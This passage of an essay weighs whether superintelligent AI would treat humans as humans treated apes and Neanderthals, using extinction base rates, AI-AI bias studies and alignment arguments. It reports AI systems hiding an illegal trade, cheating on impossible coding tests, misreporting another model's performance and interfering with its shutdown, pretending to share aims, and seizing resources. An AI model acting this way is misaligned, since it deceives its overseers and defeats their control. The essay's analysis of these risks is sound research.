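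Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it like this:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n interviews give as much information as n_eff independent ones, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same household. Raising 4 to the power n_eff estimates roughly how strong the evidence from five relatives is.

| Correlation between cases (ρ) | Effective number of cases | Odds against default care |
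|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 47 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

Nobody can measure ρ, the correlation between these cases, but it is probably high because they all involve the same kind of brain. It is below 1, since people rescued the mountain gorillas while Borneo's orangutans declined.

The 4 to 1 ratio doesn't fit every case either. If modern humans displaced Neanderthals too slowly for anyone to notice, the Neanderthals could easily have died out even if their neighbours were kind. If the chance of extinction was 0.7 with kind neighbours and 0.9 with indifferent ones, their extinction is evidence of only about 1.3 to 1 against default care.

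The cases that support optimism are also not independent signs that capable minds become kind. The recovery of the mountain gorillas, the end of invasive research and the court rulings for Sandra and Cecilia all happened within about 60 years, and much of the money and many of the ideas came from the same few rich countries.

Other apes provide some evidence about how a stronger party other than humans treats a weaker one. Chimpanzees killed gorilla infants at Loango and fed peacefully beside gorillas in the Goualougo Triangle. But chimpanzees have never controlled what happens to gorillas as a species. We would learn more from a second technological civilisation with its own weaker relatives than from any number of further human cases.

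### Base rates from extinctions

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one they want to predict. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried this for superhuman AI. One of his reference classes was the arrival of species much more intelligent than those already present, and he asked how many other species died out as a result.

He began with an estimate that half of megafauna (very large animal) species went extinct after humans arrived, between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. Because he knew of no other intelligent species that had caused an extinction, he calculated an average for intelligent species by dividing the human figure by the number of great ape species, including humans, and then by the number of primate species. He also included invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an island without being especially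 intelligent.

| Reference class | Share of species lost |
|---|---|
| Megafauna after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same loss, averaged over eight great ape species including humans | 6.25% |
| The same loss, averaged over 450 primate species | 0.11% |
| Island birds, for each predatory mammal that people introduced | 0.58% |
| Island birds, for each plant-eating mammal that people introduced | 0% |

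For the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives, the weighted average for this class was 6.7%, and the geometric mean was 0.5%. The two differ so much because very small estimates pull a geometric mean down. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.5%, for example, is about 25%, while their geometric mean is 5%. So even within one class, the method of averaging can change the answer more than tenfold.

Dividing by eight is the most questionable step. It gives the average effect of a new great ape species, and most of those species were never able to wipe out another species. That average may be reasonable for someone who doubts that AI will change the world much. But the second species argument concerns an AI as far above humans as humans are above other animals, and the undivided figure fits that case better, although it comes from a single species. Similarly, Freitas-Groff leaned towards thinking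 his estimates were too low, because an AI's absolute intelligence could matter as well as its lead over humans. He also said they could be too high, because humans may get to design the AI.

His other classes included known threats such as asteroids, past inventions and faulty products. Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. On these figures, AI is more likely to take control of a large share of resources than to wipe people out, which is roughly what has happened to the great apes so far. In the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he wrote that the exercise had lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction but raised his view of AI's importance, and that his final estimates were still higher than these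 starting points.

A reader suggested that extinct humans would be a better comparison than mammoths, because AI may compete more directly with humans than humans did with most large animals. An estimate for extinct humans had been considered but left out because it was so uncertain. By that estimate, modern humans might have caused the extinction of about one *Homo* species in 18, or 5.6%, and climate or interbreeding accounted for most of the rest.

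The same fossils can also suggest a figure near 100%. The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* uses the loss of large animals to argue that intelligent agents can cause extinctions quickly. One commenter added that perhaps a dozen upright, highly social, human-like species have lived in the past several million years, and that ours outcompeted and wiped out all the others. The commenter expected us to die out like *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* if AI starts competing with us ecologically.

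But *Homo sapiens* cannot have killed off *Homo habilis*, which disappeared more than a million years before our species existed. Some of these species may have been our ancestors, in which case they evolved into later species instead of being outcompeted by them. And almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, so the fact that only one of a dozen survives is weak evidence that it got rid of the others.

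One of the two readings includes only extinctions that modern humans probably caused and excludes absorption, while the other includes every hominin that no longer exists. Counting the living great apes would give 0%, but only because an ape that had died out would not be on the list.

According to the forum post, Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer of them than other continents did. This could be encouraging if people and AI adapt to each other gradually. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to *Homo sapiens*, and much longer for earlier hominins.

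None of these classes matches AI closely enough to give a probability, but they do help show which assumptions a confident forecast depends on. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of wiping out humanity because of what happened to the mammoths has assumed that AI will resemble humans rather than the average primate, while a forecast of 0.1% depends on the opposite assumption.

### Theories that suit their time

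The choice of evidence may also reflect what people already fear. The historian Peter Sahlins argues in Popular Archeology's *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror* (2026) that people have long used Neanderthals to think about themselves, including their own violence and threats to their survival as a species. In the traditional story, cleverer and better-armed *Homo sapiens* invaded Europe, slaughtered Neanderthal men and raped the women. Sahlins calls this a colonial fable and traces the myth to the late 19th century. In an extract from his forthcoming book, published as *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* (Sahlins and Osborne, 2026), he argues that theories of Neanderthal extinction often contain the fears of the society that produced them.

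He can draw on many earlier accounts. Nautilus' *Our Neanderthal Complex* quotes the guide to a 1933 museum display in Chicago, which said that the part of the Neanderthal brain responsible for "the higher faculties" was not fully developed. Peeters and Zwart describe how researchers have since gone from seeing Neanderthals as primitive brutes to seeing them as basically human, although they still search for some minimal difference that sets modern humans apart.

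If Sahlins is right, arguments about AI that rely on Neanderthals can become circular. Someone who finds the conquest story convincing because they already fear a more capable rival cannot use it as independent evidence for that fear. The same problem arises if someone's hope of merging with AI makes them favor the idea that modern humans and Neanderthals merged.

A theory that suits its time can still be true, however. The best safeguard is evidence that could have contradicted it. For example, late Neanderthals lack recent modern human ancestry, which counts against genetic dilution regardless of what people fear or hope for.

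### What developers can select

The most important difference in favour of optimism is that people build AI systems, test them and decide which ones to keep, whereas gorillas had no say in how the human mind evolved.

Dogs are the nearest parallel in nature. People turned wolves into animals that mostly like and obey them by letting the friendlier ones breed over many generations. But the breeders were stronger than the animals throughout, and a dog that turned out badly could do only limited damage. AI developers are trying to shape something that may become stronger than they are.

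Selection also works only on what people can observe. Suppose a tenth of candidate systems only pretend to share human aims, and pass every test as often as the rest. Testing would not change the proportion of pretenders. A test that caught half of them would reduce it from 10% to about 5%, which might be far too high for a system that will run power stations and train its successors.

### What AI learns from human writing

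Language models learn from an enormous amount of human text, so they start out with human ideas about kindness and honesty. Early humans had no comparable source of information about what gorillas want.

The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in late 2025 that this was already producing good values. He argued that models learn what is good and bad from the text, that further training then easily pushes them towards the good, and that developers can use each well-behaved model to help align the next. He thought that models mostly misbehave when they infer that people want them to. In one experiment, a model playing a stock trader received an illegal tip, and its managers hinted heavily that the firm needed money. The model made the trade and hid the reason. The rate of such behaviour rose to nearly 100% when the instructions strongly encouraged it and fell to nearly zero when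 they strongly discouraged it. He also cited work by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who trained a model against lying with a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

One reply cited Anthropic's evaluation of its Claude Opus 4.5 model. Testers gave the model impossible programming tasks, asked it to say if a task could not be done, and told it not to write code that merely passed the tests. It still cheated 35% of the time, which is hard to explain as an attempt to do what people wanted.

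Human writing also describes how people treat animals. A model that learned human attitudes perfectly would learn that most people sympathise with orangutans and still buy palm oil, even though producing it destroys orangutan habitat. A superintelligence that imitated people might treat us well if it came to see us as its equals, but we would have much less reason to expect this if it saw us as we see apes.

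Carlsmith, writing shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, thinks that AI motives may turn out to be quite alien, but that this need not be fatal. He accepts that an AI set on shaping the whole future would need almost exactly the right goals. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects any chance to seize power, which leaves more room for error. He compares such an AI to image-recognition software, which can misread a doctored picture in a way no person would and still be reliable enough to use. He also complains that pessimists treat strange AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

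The local custom of not eating mountain gorillas helps protect them even from people who don't care what gorillas want, but it doesn't stop a farmer from clearing their forest. Carlsmith acknowledges the same danger with AI, which might follow its rules and find a harmful option that they don't cover. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to turn down power, and he wants people to move on from that situation quickly.

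Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, expects much worse. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, so they are roughly as considerate as the people they imitate. But he argues that a system that searches for whatever works is ruthless by default. If it is meant to learn "it's bad to lie" through such a search, it may instead learn "it's bad to get caught lying", because both rules score equally well whenever nobody finds out.

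Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of AI systems in a box for thousands of years, then opening it to find new sciences and industries. Human civilisation has done the equivalent without outside help. He argues that the systems would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and that only results could guide those decisions for so long. The influence of the original human text would fade with each century. If developers find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks they will do it by adding the dangerous kind of search, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the models reaching a limit.

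A commenter objected that humans invented all those sciences by pursuing results, yet are not ruthless. An AI that imitated people deeply enough might pick up their way of inventing things along with their social instincts. Byrnes replied that models imitate what a person knows much better than they imitate how a person goes on learning for years. I think an AI could pick up both, as the commenter suggests, but the human example gives little assurance that this would make it gentle. People who pursue results are gentle mainly towards those who trigger their social instincts. For example, planters who wanted palm oil cleared the orangutans' forest.

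If Byrnes is right, the history of the apes is too hopeful a guide to how AI would treat humans. Humans had evolved some sympathy before they gained power over apes, and the apes still declined. A superintelligence of the kind he describes would start without any sympathy.

### Food, land and energy

Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals, but an AI doesn't need food. The Scientific American opinion piece *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) suggests that humans could keep a niche because machines don't need oxygen or organic food. The machines might mine the outer planets and leave Earth to us, much as bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants.

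Under the competition equations, Neanderthals facing a 10% advantage could survive an overlap in resources of up to 0.91. If AI could get ten times as much out of the same resources, humans would survive only if the overlap was below 0.1. A more capable competitor can therefore be dangerous even if it needs much less of what we need.

AI's needs overlap somewhat with those of humans, because data centres and solar farms use land and water. Planters on Borneo did not want the fruit that orangutans eat, but they wanted the land where it grew. A difference in diet therefore supports the hopeful view only if AI also gets its land and energy from somewhere else.

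For now AI systems also depend on people, who build the chips, run the power stations and repair the cables. Modern humans never depended on Neanderthals in this way. Their dependence on people gives AI systems a strong reason to keep people alive, but the reason weakens as machines take over that work.

### Copies and speed

A human population that grows by 0.8% a year doubles in about 87 years. A company can copy a trained AI as fast as it can find computers to run the copies, and each copy has the original's abilities from the start.

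This would make displacement much harder to overlook. With a tenfold advantage and complete overlap, the competition equations give a decline of up to 7.2% a year, enough to halve a population in less than ten years. Modern humans may not have noticed Neanderthals declining by 0.2% a year, but an AI could hardly miss a decline this fast. People would notice too and have some chance to object, but very little time to act.

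Speed is mostly a reason to worry more about AI. The Virunga gorillas had a national park for more than half a century before their numbers began to recover. If moral concern in AI systems also took several rounds of mistakes to develop, humans might not survive the early ones. But developers can correct a model in weeks, and a correction reaches every copy.

Copying also removes variety, and it is less clear which side that favours. Most people did nothing for mountain gorillas, but Dian Fossey's work helped to save them. A million copies of one AI might include no one like her if the AI is indifferent, but also no poachers if it is kind.

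### Trade and agreements

Gorillas cannot offer humans anything in return for leaving a forest alone, or complain about a broken promise, but humans can do both with AI. This is a reason for hope, although trade alone may help humans less than it first appears.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 machine parts or check 100 contracts, while a person can design one part or check ten contracts. The AI is better at both jobs. But it gives up one design for every contract it checks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. Both can therefore gain if the AI pays the person to check contracts.

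The person's wage in this example also has an upper limit. The AI could do the person's hour of work, ten contracts, in six minutes. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1 in electricity and equipment, it would pay at most ten cents for an hour of the person's work. Trade would still benefit both sides, but the person could not live on that wage. To do well, people would have to own land, shares or something else of value, and the AI would have to respect their ownership.

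An AI might keep an agreement that people had made with it while they still had something to bargain with. Such agreements have a mixed record in human history. The United States ratified more than 350 treaties with Native American nations between 1778 and 1871, and broke many of them as its power grew. Yet in 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the harvestable salmon. The tribes could not have forced the government to comply. They won because the courts still had authority and the government obeyed them. Gorillas could not have won protection this way because they had no treaty to enforce.

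An agreement with AI could outlast the balance of power that produced it, if the AI continued to accept some institution that enforced it. Competition would make such an agreement harder to maintain. In the Scientific American piece's example, one country run by AI devotes itself to its human population, while another spends less on people and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first. The piece concludes that people should try to stay economically relevant and act early, while they have the most influence.

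### Whether AI systems favour AI-written text

Researchers can also test how existing AI systems treat humans, animals and one another. The best-known work on humans concerns AI shopping assistants and similar agents. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) took 109 products from an online shop and had language models write new descriptions from the products' listed features. They then asked models which of two products to recommend to a client. Both were the same product, but one description was written by a person and the other by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders.

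When GPT-4 had written the AI description, GPT-4 chose it 88% of the time, while research assistants who didn't know who had written each description chose it 28% of the time. The gap was smaller for summaries of scientific papers, at 77% against 60%, so the models may simply have written better summaries.

The team published a larger version in 2025 that added film summaries and used five models as both writers and judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt that study's results from 21,828 choices. Every model chose AI-written product descriptions more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77–95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. If assistants like these replaced human shoppers, a seller who wrote their own advertisement and competed with one by GPT-4 would win 5–23% of the time, down from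 about 64%.

Żatuchin then checked whether each model favoured its own writing. For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. He shuffled the judges' labels in all 120 possible ways to see whether chance could explain this difference, and 29 of the arrangements produced one at least as large. Across products, papers and films, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test could have missed a small preference for their own writing, but it would be much smaller than the models' preference for AI writing in general.

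The models therefore seem to prefer a certain style of prose rather than show loyalty to their own kind, since nobody told them who had written each description. People show something closer to loyalty. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), readers had little preference between unlabelled human and AI texts, but preferred whichever text was labelled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. A similar swap with AI judges would be a better test of whether they favour AI as such.

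AI assistants' preference for AI prose could still harm people. Laurito and colleagues warn that people might have to pay for AI help to compete, and that small disadvantages in many markets could add up. Human workers could lose customers to assistants without any hostility on the assistants' part, as orangutans lost their forest to buyers who had nothing against them.

Hiring may already work this way. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) simulated recruitment in 24 occupations, using language models as the recruiters. Applicants who had used the same model to write their CVs were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own. Unlike Żatuchin, they found that models preferred their own writing to other models', so the question is still open.

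### How AI systems weigh animals and other AIs

How a model treats animals is a rough test of how it regards the weak. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues gave language models 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. The models reliably recognised the discrimination but rarely condemned it. Like many people, they often justified harm to farm animals but refused to justify harm to other animals.

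The team also asked models whom to save in an emergency. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people did. But when the team described a human and an animal as having equal mental ability, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal had greater ability, they tended to choose the animal. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models care about mental ability and not about species. This principle would be alarming for humans facing a superintelligence, because we would be the less capable party.

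Other experiments concern how models value AI systems. Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and worked out from the answers how much the models seemed to value each outcome. They reported that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of certain people. The method forces a choice every time, so a model with no settled view can appear to have a firm one.

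Models sometimes go further than stating a preference. In 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues gave leading models tasks that would lead to the shutdown or deletion of another AI model. Some of them misreported the other model's performance or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect it. This could be default care, since one system protected another that could not protect itself, but the models may have been acting out stories about loyal machines from their training text. Even if the concern were real, it would be little comfort to humans, because the models deceived the people who had ordered the shutdown.

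### Why these tests have limited reach

Experiments on AI models are better evidence about systems with roughly today's abilities and responsibilities than about much more powerful ones. A model in an experiment has almost no power over the people testing it and gives up nothing by being kind. Similarly, someone who watched humans in Africa 100,000 years ago would have seen no threat to chimpanzees or gorillas, and could not have predicted what people with guns, chainsaws and bank loans would do to them.

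Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. What a model writes about animals or other AIs may reflect the answers its developers rewarded, and the model could act differently when it has a job to finish. Most of the studies used models that their developers have since replaced, and further training can change such attitudes in either direction.

Finally, agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems because the models, like the five human cases, are not independent. Different companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, and Żatuchin's results suggest that the models end up with similar tastes. Five models that all treat people well are closer to one observation than to five, and a superintelligence trained differently might not resemble any of them.
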